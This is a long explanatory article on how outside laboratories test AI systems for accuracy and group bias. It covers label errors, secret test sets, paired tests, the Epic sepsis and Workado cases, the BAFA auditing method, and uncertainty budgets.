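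PTB's *Test Report* (2026) records that PTB passed Hexagon's program QUINDOS 2026 in February 2026 after finding all deviations in position and size below 0.10 micrometres. PTB relied on Hexagon's declaration that QUINDOS 2026 had processed the data. A laboratory testing a fraud program would do better to run the program itself, since a supplier could otherwise have its staff answer the difficult cases.

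PTB wants to extend the service to AI. In 2024 it showed a demonstrator that checks software for interpreting magnetic resonance images of the heart, according to PhotonicNet, a German photonics network. The team tried it on public competition data, with medical experts' assessments as the reference. The team still needed clinical partners to build what it called a "golden dataset". *Metric Hub* (2026), which PTB staff helped to write, collects measures for judging the quality of medical data and includes decision trees for picking measures to suit the intended use. It could help with the choice of cases.

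PTB (2025) suggested that it could become the first metrology institute in the world to certify AI algorithms. According to PTB's own description of its service, *TraCIM*, tests for AI in medicine and manufacturing are under development. In *Metrological AI Reliability Verification* (September 2025), Zeuner and Couvreur of the Swiss metrology institute found no public scheme for qualifying AI applications in measurement systems, and thought that such a scheme might build on TraCIM.

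The extension is difficult because a set of points has one least-squares best-fitting sphere, which any correct calculation will find, but no formula gives the true edge of a heart chamber in a scan. The chain for the heart software therefore ends with the experts who drew the outlines, however carefully PTB runs the comparison.

### What wrong reference answers do

Suppose a system answers yes or no and is right with probability *a*. The labels are wrong with probability *e*, independently of the system's errors. The system's answer matches the label if both are right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)*e*. With only two possible answers, two wrong ones must be the same. The apparent accuracy is therefore

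*A* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

Suppose a system is 97% accurate in each of two groups, but 2% of the labels are wrong in one group and 8% in the other. The system will appear to be 95.1% accurate in the first group and 89.5% in the second. A fair system would then fail a test that allows a gap of five points between groups.

Labels can be less accurate for one group than for others. For example, an investigator may find foreign documents harder to check. Volkov and colleagues note that their annotators all had a European background and were unfamiliar with some of ImageNet's classes, such as the abaya (a robe that some Muslim women wear).

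Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

*a* = (*A* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

For the second group, the corrected accuracy is (0.895 − 0.08)/0.84, which is again 97%. To make this correction, the tester must estimate *e* for each group by having a random sample of that group's cases re-examined with a better method. If the tester knows only that *e* lies between 6% and 10%, the second group's corrected accuracy could be anywhere from about 95% to 99%, and the uncertainty budget has to include that range.

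Label errors distort the true positive rate far more when positives are rare. Suppose investigators in the fraud test misjudge 2% of fraudulent claims and 2% of honest ones. They would record one of the 50 frauds as honest and 19 of the 950 honest claims as fraudulent. The program would have flagged about 41 of the 68 claims recorded as fraudulent, so its true positive rate would appear to be 60% instead of 80%.

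Even equal label error rates can create an apparent difference between groups. The hiring program had a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, but half of group A and only a fifth of group B could do the job. If 2% of labels were wrong in each group, the measured rates would be 78.6% for group A and 74.7% for group B.

### When the labels and the system share their mistakes

The correction fails if the labels and the system tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose 8% of labels are wrong, and a system that is 90% accurate repeats every one of those mistakes. It will match the labels 98% of the time. A perfect system would match only 92% of them, so the worse system would score higher on the test.

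Here the formula gives a corrected accuracy of 107%. The tester can tell from this that something is wrong, because a system's true match rate cannot exceed 1 − *e* when errors are independent. When fewer errors are shared, the formula does not reveal the problem in this way.

The system and the reference labels can share errors if the supplier trained the system on labels from the same annotators, or from others with the same habits. This can also happen if annotators see a model's suggestions. The ImageNet annotators saw suggestions from image models, and Volkov and colleagues list this among the possible sources of bias in their labels.

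With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventional models trained on labelled images, but by 5–6% for multimodal language models, which handle both text and images. The conventional models may have learned some of the old labels' mistakes, which would have raised their old scores. The new labels may also favour the multimodal models, because annotators saw suggestions from such models in a later round of checking. The new scoring accepts any of several correct labels for an image, which makes the old and new scores harder to compare.

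Even when time is short, a tester should recheck a random sample of the cases where the system and the label agree, as well as cases where they disagree. Many label errors are found among the disagreements. In a study of difficult images that Volkov and colleagues describe, annotators accepted the language model GPT-4o's answer in about half the cases where it had disagreed with theirs. But rechecking only the disagreements corrects the label errors that lower the system's score and misses those that raise it. In the example above, it would leave the score at 98%.

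### How often labels are wrong

The best recent figures come from image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the labels of several test sets with later human judgements.

| Test set | Wrong labels | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 11.1% | The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues |
| ImageNet validation set | 15.7% | An earlier relabelling, from classes that models proposed |
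| ImageNet-A, photographs that a standard model misclassified | 10% (5–16%) | One annotator, on a sample |
| ImageNet-Hard, the part taken from ImageNet | 32% | The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | About 50 votes per image |

Volkov and colleagues put the figure for their own relabelling at about 12%, and Guo left out images that the annotators were unsure about. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000, which probably explains much of the difference between them. Label errors also occur in tests where software has to locate objects in a scene rather than give each picture one label, as *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) documents.

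The two ImageNet relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. The value of *e* a tester uses in the correction therefore depends on who rechecked the labels. These figures also come from everyday photographs, so they cannot be used as the error rate of fraud investigators or radiologists.

A laboratory that builds a demanding test from cases that earlier systems got wrong may mostly be collecting its own labelling mistakes. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 of a set of image classifiers got wrong, according to the labels. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label. The classifiers had often given a better answer than the label.

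Correcting the labels sometimes changes scores and rankings only slightly. When Guo rescored models on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.2, and models in the top ten moved by up to two places. A change of that size could still alter the sign-off decision if a system's result is close to the tolerance.

### Which group does each person belong to?

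A test of bias needs a second reference, for the group each person belongs to, and the choice of reference depends on the requirement. The person's own account of their ethnicity is the natural reference for ethnic discrimination, but a tester checking whether a camera or optical sensor works poorly on dark skin needs to know each person's skin colour.

Self-reported identity has the shortest chain to trace, because the person is the authority on their own identity. It is less reliable when the form's categories don't fit, or when people answer differently on different occasions. People can also decline to answer, and those who do may not be typical of their group.

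Testers can use official records instead of asking people about themselves. These records are reliable for facts that an authority documented at the time, such as a date of birth. A recorded ethnicity, however, may be what a clerk or police officer assumed, and the tester may have no way to tell whether it was. Country of birth is easier to document, but it is not the same as ethnicity.

For skin tone, a rater can compare a person or a photograph with a printed scale, such as the six-type Fitzpatrick scale or the ten-shade Monk scale. Fitzpatrick's types describe how skin burns and tans, so they measure colour only indirectly. Raters may disagree, and in a photograph the lighting and camera settings alter the shade. An instrument that measures the light reflected from the skin avoids the rater's judgement, and a laboratory can calibrate it against tiles of known colour. The reading is then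 traceable, but it applies only to that patch of skin on that day, and the person has to be present.

When none of these is available, testers use statistical proxies, which estimate a person's group from a surname, an address or a face. Suppose the proxy's errors are unrelated to the system's. If a share *m* of the people the proxy puts in group A belong to group B, and a share *n* of those it puts in group B belong to group A, the measured gap is (1 − *m* − *n*) times the real one. With 10% wrong in each group, the fraud program's gap of 7.6 points would be measured as 6.1. The tester could correct this by dividing the measured gap by 0.8.

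Proxies based on addresses can easily break that assumption. Suppose each group has 1,000 honest claimants, and 600 from group B but only 100 from group A live in a certain district. The program wrongly flags 20% of honest claimants in the district and 10% elsewhere, whichever group they belong to. The real false positive rates are 11% for group A and 16% for group B, a gap of five points. A proxy that assigns everyone in the district to group B and everyone else to group A would give 10% for group A and 20% for group B, a gap of ten points. The correction would then increase the estimated gap further, to about 18 points.

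A tester who has to use a proxy can ask a random sample of the people in the test which group they belong to. Comparing their answers with the proxy gives *m* and *n*. The tester can then check whether the simple correction is safe to use by comparing the system's error rates when these people are grouped by their answers with its error rates when they are grouped by the proxy.

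## How do outside testers design the test?

The design of a test depends largely on how much the supplier cooperates. A laboratory with a copy of the software can run it on thousands of cases that the supplier has never seen. A researcher with no cooperation may have to open an account and use the product as a customer.

### A secret test set

The supplier gives working software to the laboratory, which runs it on test cases and keeps the correct answers secret. NIST tests face recognition software this way. The supplier cannot tune its product to cases it has never seen, and the laboratory can test several products on the same cases.

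Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested software that checks retinal photographs of people with diabetes for eye damage. In England, trained graders examine more than 12 million of these photographs a year. The software would clear low-risk patients, so that graders only had to examine photographs from the rest.

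The team invited 25 suppliers and gave them 15 months to submit their software, and eight did. The team ran all eight products on a secure server, using 1.2 million photographs from about 200,000 consecutive appointments in north-east London. It stored the human grades separately, out of the suppliers' reach. The final human grade for each patient's worse eye was the reference standard, and any disease serious enough for referral counted as a positive.

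| Product | True positive rate | False positive rate | True positive rate, White patients | True positive rate, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 96.4% | 94.2% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 91.0% | 83.9% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 87.8% | 85.3% |
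| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 87.6% | 80.3% |

The screening programme expects its human graders to catch more than 85% of referable disease and to flag fewer than 20% of the other patients. Of the eight products, only Remidio met both standards. But false alarms matter less when a person checks every flag, and all eight caught more than 95% of the two most severe grades of disease.

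Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that the products performed equitably across groups. This fits the severe grades, where a given product's true positive rate typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. It fits less well for referable disease as a whole, where DRISTi and Retmarker each detected about seven percentage points less of the disease in Black patients than in White patients. DRISTi also had a lower false alarm rate among Black patients (38% against 54%), so it may give them lower scores in general.

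The main weakness is that suppliers chose whether to take part. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other 17 may have stayed away for fear of poor results, so the table is weak evidence about the market as a whole. A buyer could solve this by refusing to consider any product that has not taken the test. The reference standard is also incomplete, because a second grader rechecked only 10% of the patients whom the first grader had passed as healthy. If a product spotted disease that the first grader had missed, the finding would usually have counted as a false positive.

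A secret test set also becomes less useful with repeated use. A supplier that submits many versions and sees each score can keep whatever changes raise the score, even if they help only on the cases in that set.

### Past records

An institution can also compare a system's scores with its own records of what later happened. This shows how the system performs on that institution's cases, with its equipment and record-keeping habits.

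Epic Systems, a company that makes software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In a 2021 study, researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model therefore caught about a third of the sepsis cases.

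The researchers also reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The Michigan result was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, while the pooled AUC from three outside studies was 0.65, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

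Epic and the University of Michigan researchers had partly measured different things. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different error rates. They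 also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no other major differences.

These figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before their blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught 42% of sepsis cases there instead of 60%.

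A system already in use can also influence the records that testers judge it by. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. They were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a new version of a sepsis prediction model at the nine hospitals of one US health system without showing clinicians its scores. The model scored patients in 198,494 visits and stays. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

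The choice of patients made an even bigger difference. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and very few of them had sepsis. Under the same definition, the AUC was 0.89 for everyone but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. A tester can therefore raise a system's AUC by including more easy cases. The test plan should fix the definition and the patient group in advance, and the group should match the patients for whom the hospital will use the alerts.

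Most of these testers were second parties under the ISO/IEC definition, because they worked for health systems that used the model or were considering it. They still had no reason to protect Epic's reputation.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester gives the system two inputs that differ in a single attribute, such as the name on a CV. The tester doesn't need a reference standard for whether the applicant could do the job, because if the two CVs are otherwise identical, any difference in the answers must come from the name or from chance.

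The method comes from research on employers. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* describes a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs in reply to real job advertisements. CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical CVs with African-American-sounding names.

Researchers can now ask language models the same kind of question thousands of times. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of CVs, with one Black and one White applicant in each pair. It measures the callback gap, the percentage of White applicants who get a "yes" minus the percentage of Black applicants who do.

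Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer cancel out. If only the White applicant gets a "yes" in *b* pairs and only the Black applicant does in *c* pairs, out of *n* independent pairs in total, then

gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with standard uncertainty √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

Suppose *b* is 600 and *c* is 360 (invented numbers). With 24,024 pairs, the gap is 1.0 percentage point and its standard uncertainty is 0.13 points. If the tester had used two unrelated samples of 24,024 CVs each, and about half the applicants had got a "yes", the uncertainty would have been 0.46 points. Pairing helps because the two CVs share everything else that might affect the answer.

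Some language models give different answers when asked the same question again. The tester should therefore also submit some CVs twice with the same name, to find out how often the answer changes without any change to the input.

The findings of these tests conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that one group of researchers found that models gave worse advice for names associated with women and racial minorities, and the worst advice for Black women. Another group used 750,000 prompts and found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names. Vohra and Ravikiran tested hiring, lending and medical triage with a plan they registered in advance. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, about two of the 36 would be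 expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the format of the question mattered about as much as the applicant's group. In one format the model rated each application, and in the other it ranked applications against each other. Ranking can magnify a tiny preference. If a model scores one CV at 80.1 and an otherwise identical CV at 80.0, the ratings are practically equal, but the first CV ranks higher every time. The tester should use whichever format the employer will use.

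Changing a name isolates the effect of that name, which is narrower than the effect of race or sex. Names also suggest class, age, religion and region, so a gap in results between two names could come from any of these. Using many names for each group makes it less likely that one unusual name drives the result, but it doesn't help if, say, most of the names chosen for one group also suggest a poorer background.

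A system can also treat groups differently without responding to names. Suppose a hiring program ignores names but invites 50% of applicants from one district and 20% of those from elsewhere. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B live in that district, the program will invite 38% of group A and 26% of group B, but a paired test that changes only the name would find no gap.

Parts of an application other than the name can also reveal a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that language models make covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that nine openly available models picked up demographic identity from the prose of CVs without identifying details. A paired test can therefore provide good evidence that a system reacts to names, but passing one is weak evidence that the system treats groups equally. To measure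 the difference in outcomes between groups, the tester also needs a sample of real applications.

### Real and simulated accounts

Some systems, such as social media feeds and advertising systems, draw their inputs from a person's past behaviour, location and contacts, which an outside tester cannot simply type in. The tester can instead create accounts and use them in chosen ways, or recruit real users who agree to record what they are shown.

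Researchers have used such methods to study discrimination in online advertising and the effects of personalised search results. In a 2015 study that Cen and Alur list, Datta and colleagues simulated 1,000 people browsing the web. They set half the profiles to male and half to female in Google's ad settings, sent them all to job-related websites and recorded the advertisements they received. Advertisements from a career-coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the male profiles and 318 times for the female ones.

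The researchers assigned the gender themselves and kept the browsing the same, so they could attribute the difference to the gender setting. But they could not tell from outside who was responsible. The advertiser might have asked for male viewers, or Google's software might have learned that men clicked on the advertisement more often.

With this design, testers can examine the live product without the supplier's cooperation. However, simulated users lack years of ordinary history, and a platform may detect and block them. Real users have that history, but volunteers may not be typical. They also differ from one another in many ways at once, so researchers have to look for natural experiments, in which something outside the researchers' control changes one factor but not the others.

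Cen and Alur also describe audits that change what real users see, for example through a browser extension that rearranges search results. These audits can measure how people react to a system's output, which a test of the software alone cannot do. Account-based tests need a running product, so for sign-off they are most useful after the system is in service.

### Checking an advertised claim

Suppliers sometimes make advertising claims that are specific enough to test. The tester decides what to measure based on the claim, takes the conditions of use from the advertisement, and checks whether the product performs as claimed.

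In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, announced a settlement with Workado. The company had advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. The FTC, citing "independent testing", put the program's accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%.

The FTC's August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, gives the details. Students in Norway, not Workado, developed the product's model for an undergraduate thesis and published it for anyone to use. They trained it only on abstracts of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% from the students' results on academic text, but promoted the product mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, including text from other AI models. It never tested the product on such text.

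The students had, and their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%. The 53% figure is a true positive rate, though the announcement calls it the accuracy rate. Their model recognised 53.2% of the non-academic texts that AI had written. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) is more precise and applies the figure only to AI-generated text.

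The difference matters because the FTC also compared the product to a coin toss. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model would have mislabeled about 4% of the human texts as AI-written, compared with half for a coin toss. The advertised 98% would still be far from true.

The students were independent of Workado but were testing their own model, and the complaint mentions no test by the FTC itself, so this wasn't strictly third-party testing either. The FTC didn't need its own test, because it could also object that Workado had made its claim without evidence.

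A tester can often refute an exaggerated accuracy claim with a small sample. If a product were 98% accurate, it would make about two errors in 100 randomly chosen texts, and the chance of ten or more would be below one in 10,000. Confirming that a product is 98% accurate rather than 96% takes many more texts.

The FTC later finalized its order, which bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group unrelated to Epic Systems, had urged the FTC to make Workado submit its accuracy claims to a third-party auditor. The FTC's summary of the final order lists no such requirement.

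A buyer can use this kind of check to decide whether to believe an advertisement, but not whether the product is good enough for their purpose. The check also gives suppliers a reason to make vaguer claims, such as "industry-leading accuracy", that nobody can test.

### Choosing queries when each one costs money

A tester may want to learn as much as possible from few queries, because many suppliers charge for each query or limit how many a customer can make. Sending personal records to an outside company can also raise privacy problems.

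Simple random sampling gives every case the same chance of selection. The results are easy to interpret, but small groups contribute few cases. In the fraud test, only 250 of the 950 honest claims came from people born abroad, which is why the standard uncertainty was 2.5 points.

Stratified sampling sets how many cases come from each group. If the laboratory had ended up with 475 honest claims from each group, and the false positive rates had been the same, the uncertainty would have fallen to 2.1 points. Random sampling would have needed about 1,390 honest claims to reach the same uncertainty.

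To stratify, the laboratory has to know each claimant's country of birth before it chooses the claims, and it has to weight the groups by their real proportions when it reports an overall figure. A plain average of the two groups' false positive rates would be 11.8%, but the overall rate for this agency's honest claimants is 10%, because most of them were born in the country.

In active sampling, the tester uses the answers so far to choose the next queries. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method of this kind called BAFA, short for Bounded Active Fairness Auditor. It measures the difference in AUC between two groups:

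ΔAUC = AUC(group 0) − AUC(group 1).

For example, suppose a system scores online comments for hatefulness, and the tester already knows that its AUC for comments about group 0 is 0.90. The tester has four comments about group 1, two hateful and two harmless. The harmless ones scored 30 and 60, and one hateful comment scored 80. The tester has not yet submitted the other hateful comment.

The AUC for group 1 is the share of the four hateful–harmless pairs that the system ranks correctly. The comment that scored 80 scored higher than both harmless ones, so two pairs are already correct. The AUC would be 1.0 if the missing comment also scored higher than both, and 0.5 if it scored higher than neither. ΔAUC is therefore between −0.10 and 0.40. If the tester submits the missing comment and it scores 50, three of the four pairs are correct, so the AUC is 0.75 and ΔAUC is 0.15.

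This range would be too wide to be useful if the missing scores could take any value, because only a few hundred of the 50,000 comments have known scores. BAFA narrows the range by assuming that a small language model, called a surrogate, can imitate the system's scores. Surrogates that reproduce a known score of 80 for one comment will tend to give similar unscored comments high scores too.

### How BAFA works

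1. The tester assembles a large pool of texts with known correct answers and known groups, then submits a small stratified sample to the system and records the scores.

2. BAFA considers all the versions of the surrogate that agree with those scores. A version *h* qualifies if |*h*(*x*) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ λ for every text *x* submitted so far, where *s*(*x*) is the system's score and λ is a small allowed error.

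3. Among the qualifying versions, BAFA searches for the one with the largest ΔAUC across the pool and the one with the smallest. These two values are the ends of the interval. AUC changes in jumps when two scores swap places, so the search uses a smooth approximation.

4. If half the width of the interval is no more than a chosen error ε, BAFA stops and reports the midpoint. (Stopping early can affect a pass-or-fail decision, which needs a rule of its own.)

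5. Otherwise, BAFA looks for the remaining texts on which the two extreme versions disagree most, measured by |*h*max(*x*) − *h*min(*x*)|. It submits a batch of these to the system, adds the scores to the record and returns to step 2.

Each new answer rules out some versions of the surrogate, so the interval should shrink. BAFA skips texts on which the extreme versions already agree, because the answers would rule out little.

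### What BAFA saves

Hartmann and colleagues tried BAFA on two systems, with a pool of about 50,000 texts for each. One was a hate-speech detector they had deliberately made unfair by training it on altered labels, which gave it a ΔAUC of about 0.14. The other was GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model from OpenAI, which they used to infer people's occupations from short biographies. Its ΔAUC between men and women ranged from about 0.02 to 0.045.

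The table gives the number of queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below ε. "Surrogates only" uses the interval from the surrogates but takes its queries from a stratified sample instead of choosing them actively.

| System | ε | Stratified sampling | Surrogates only | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
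| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

In its most impressive result, BAFA needed 144 queries where stratified sampling needed 5,956, a 41-fold reduction. Most of the saving comes from the surrogates, which cut the number about 13-fold before active selection cut it roughly threefold again. The 41-fold figure is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. At the low end, the reduction would be about ninefold.

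For the commercial model, which is closer to what an outside tester would face, the saving at the stricter setting was about fivefold. The result at the looser setting is not very informative, because a tester who made no queries and guessed that ΔAUC was zero would have been within 0.05 of the truth.

In these comparisons, Hartmann and colleagues could tell when the error fell below ε because they knew the true ΔAUC for each pool. A real tester would not know it, so they would have to rely on the width of the interval and might need more queries before it was narrow enough to stop.

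The interval is trustworthy only if the surrogate can imitate the system well enough. For the hate-speech detector, which was built on the same kind of model as the surrogate, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. It contained the true value less often for GPT-4.1-mini, although it missed by less than 0.02 on average. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the surrogate and the system have different architectures. This seriously limits its use for sign-off, because a black-box tester often doesn't know the system's architecture.

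BAFA also needs the system to return scores, not just yes-or-no answers, and to behave the same way throughout the test. It saves money on queries but spends more on computing, because it refits the surrogates in every round. At a hypothetical price of one cent per query, the largest saving in the table would be worth $58, and the computing could easily cost more than that. The method makes more sense when queries are expensive or strictly limited, or when the tester has to repeat the audit for many groups and languages.

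BAFA does not reduce the cost of reference answers, because it needs the correct answer for every text in the pool before it starts. In the fraud test, investigators would have to examine every claim in the pool, including those BAFA never submitted to the program, and their time would probably cost far more than the queries.

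## How is an uncertainty budget drawn up?

An uncertainty budget is a table that lists every known source of uncertainty in a result, gives the size of each and shows how they combine. When the laboratory first tested the fraud program, it found a gap of 7.6 ± 5.0 points between the two groups' false positive rates. The 5.0 covered only the uncertainty from sampling claims at random. But investigators also mislabel some claims, files sometimes give the wrong country of birth, and some programs give different answers when rerun.

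According to Klauenberg and colleagues, ISO/IEC 17025 requires accredited testing laboratories to identify what contributes to the uncertainty of their results, and to evaluate or at least estimate that uncertainty.

### The GUM method

The usual method comes from JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), known as the GUM and first published in 1993. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) calls it the most widely used framework for this purpose. The method applies to numbers, so it can be used for an error rate but not for a label such as "fraudulent". It has four steps.

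1. Write the result as a function of its inputs, *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ). *Y* is the measurand, and the inputs include everything that could noticeably change the result. If the tester knows that something pushes the result in one direction, they correct for it. The uncertainty of the correction then becomes one of the inputs.

2. Estimate the standard uncertainty *u*ᵢ of each input. A Type A estimate comes from the statistics of repeated data. A Type B estimate comes from any other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate, an earlier study or informed judgement. If the tester knows only that an error lies somewhere between −*a* and +*a*, with no value likelier than another, the standard uncertainty is *a*/√3.

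3. Combine them. If the inputs' errors are independent,

   *u*²(*y*) = Σ *c*ᵢ²*u*ᵢ².

   If they are correlated,

   *u*²(*y*) = Σ *c*ᵢ²*u*ᵢ² + 2 Σ *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ*u*ᵢ*u*ⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ,

   where the second sum covers every pair of inputs and *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two, from −1 to 1. The sensitivity coefficient *c*ᵢ is how far the result moves when input *i* moves by one unit (the partial derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ).

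4. Expand. Multiplying the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor *k* gives the expanded uncertainty, *U* = *k* × *u*(*y*). With *k* = 2, the interval *y* ± *U* covers about 95%, provided that the possible errors roughly follow a bell curve and the estimates don't rest on very few observations.

Step 3 uses squares because independent errors are unlikely to all be large and in the same direction, so they partly cancel.

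Type A and Type B describe how the tester arrived at a figure, and both enter the formula in the same way. A Type B figure based on well-informed judgement can be as reliable as a Type A figure, because a standard deviation calculated from ten repeats is itself uncertain by about 24%.

### The sources of doubt in a black-box test

The supplier now revises the fraud program, and the new version uses a language model to read claimants' letters. The laboratory tests it on a larger sample. The new version wrongly flags 120 of 2,000 honest claims from people born in the country (6%) and 45 of 500 from people born abroad (9%), a gap of 3.0 percentage points. (These numbers are invented too.)

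The uncertainty from sampling is 0.53 points for the larger group and 1.28 for the smaller, which gives 1.39 for the gap. That calculation treats every claim as independent, but many people claim more than once. If the program misreads one of a person's letters, it may well misread the next, so the second claim adds less information than a claim from somebody new. When each person contributes *m* cases and the correlation between two cases from the same person is *ρ*, the variance (the square of the standard uncertainty) grows by a factor of

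1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With two claims per person and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.5. Multiplying the standard uncertainty by the square root of 1.5 raises it from 1.39 to 1.70 points.

Uncertainty can be much larger when many test recordings come from the same person. Bilson and colleagues describe a neural network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from optical pulse readings. The data set had more than 100,000 recordings but only 134 patients, 24 of whom were kept out of training. The network misclassified 20.9% of the test recordings. At the average of about 750 recordings each, 24 patients would supply some 18,000, and treating those as independent gives a standard uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points. If the errors on any two recordings from the same patient had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard uncertainty would be 2.6 points. A tester who wants a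 narrower interval needs more patients, because more recordings of the same ones would hardly help.

Comparisons between people raise a similar problem. A face recognition test that compares 1,000 people with one another has 499,500 pairs, but each person appears in 999 of them.

The next entry covers wrong reference answers. After re-examining some claims and correcting for the average effect, the laboratory judges that labelling mistakes could still move either group's false positive rate by up to one point in either direction. Dividing by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of about 0.6 for each rate. The same investigators examined both groups' claims, so an investigator who is too lenient shifts both rates the same way, and much of that shift cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Other mistakes, such as misreading a foreign document, affect mainly one group. The laboratory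 therefore sets the correlation at 0.5. The sensitivity coefficients are +1 and −1, so the squared uncertainty of the gap is 0.36 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the entry for labels is 0.6. Ignoring the correlation would have given 0.85.

Some files also list people in the wrong group, which can narrow or widen the measured gap. The laboratory checks a sample of files and sees no reason to favour either direction, so it leaves the 3.0 unchanged and allows 0.4 for this uncertainty.

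Run-to-run variation is easy to count twice. The laboratory runs the whole test ten times and finds that the gap varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Independent flips in the answers to individual claims would alone give a standard deviation of 0.4. The sampling figure already includes these flips, because it is calculated from the number of wrong flags, whatever their cause. The remaining variation is √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3 points, and it comes from something that changes many answers at once, perhaps a different configuration on the supplier's server. The laboratory had named the first run as the official one, so the full 0.3 goes into the budget. If it had reported the average of the ten runs, the entry would have been about 0.1.

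The threshold adds no uncertainty here, because the agency fixed it at 50 when it defined the measurand. It would add some if it were estimated from data. If the supplier picks the score that flags 5% of a sample of 500 honest claims, that threshold could easily flag 3% or 7% of honest claims in general. Bilson and colleagues make a similar point about satellite images, where analysts use experience to set the threshold for calling a pixel "cloud".

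### The worked budget

| Source | Type | Standard uncertainty (points) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, if every claim came from a different person | A | 1.39 | 1.92 |
| Extra for repeated people | A | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Label errors | B | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Group-label errors | B | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Run-to-run variation | A | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Threshold | – | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | | 1.87 | 3.49 |
| Expanded (*k* = 2) | | 3.7 | |

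The first two rows combine to give the 1.70. The result is 3.0 ± 3.7 points, a range of −0.7 to 6.7. Counting only sampling uncertainty would have given a range of 0.2 to 5.8, and a reader of that report would have concluded that the program treats people born abroad worse. With the full budget, the laboratory's best estimate is still 3.0, but it can't rule out that there is no gap.

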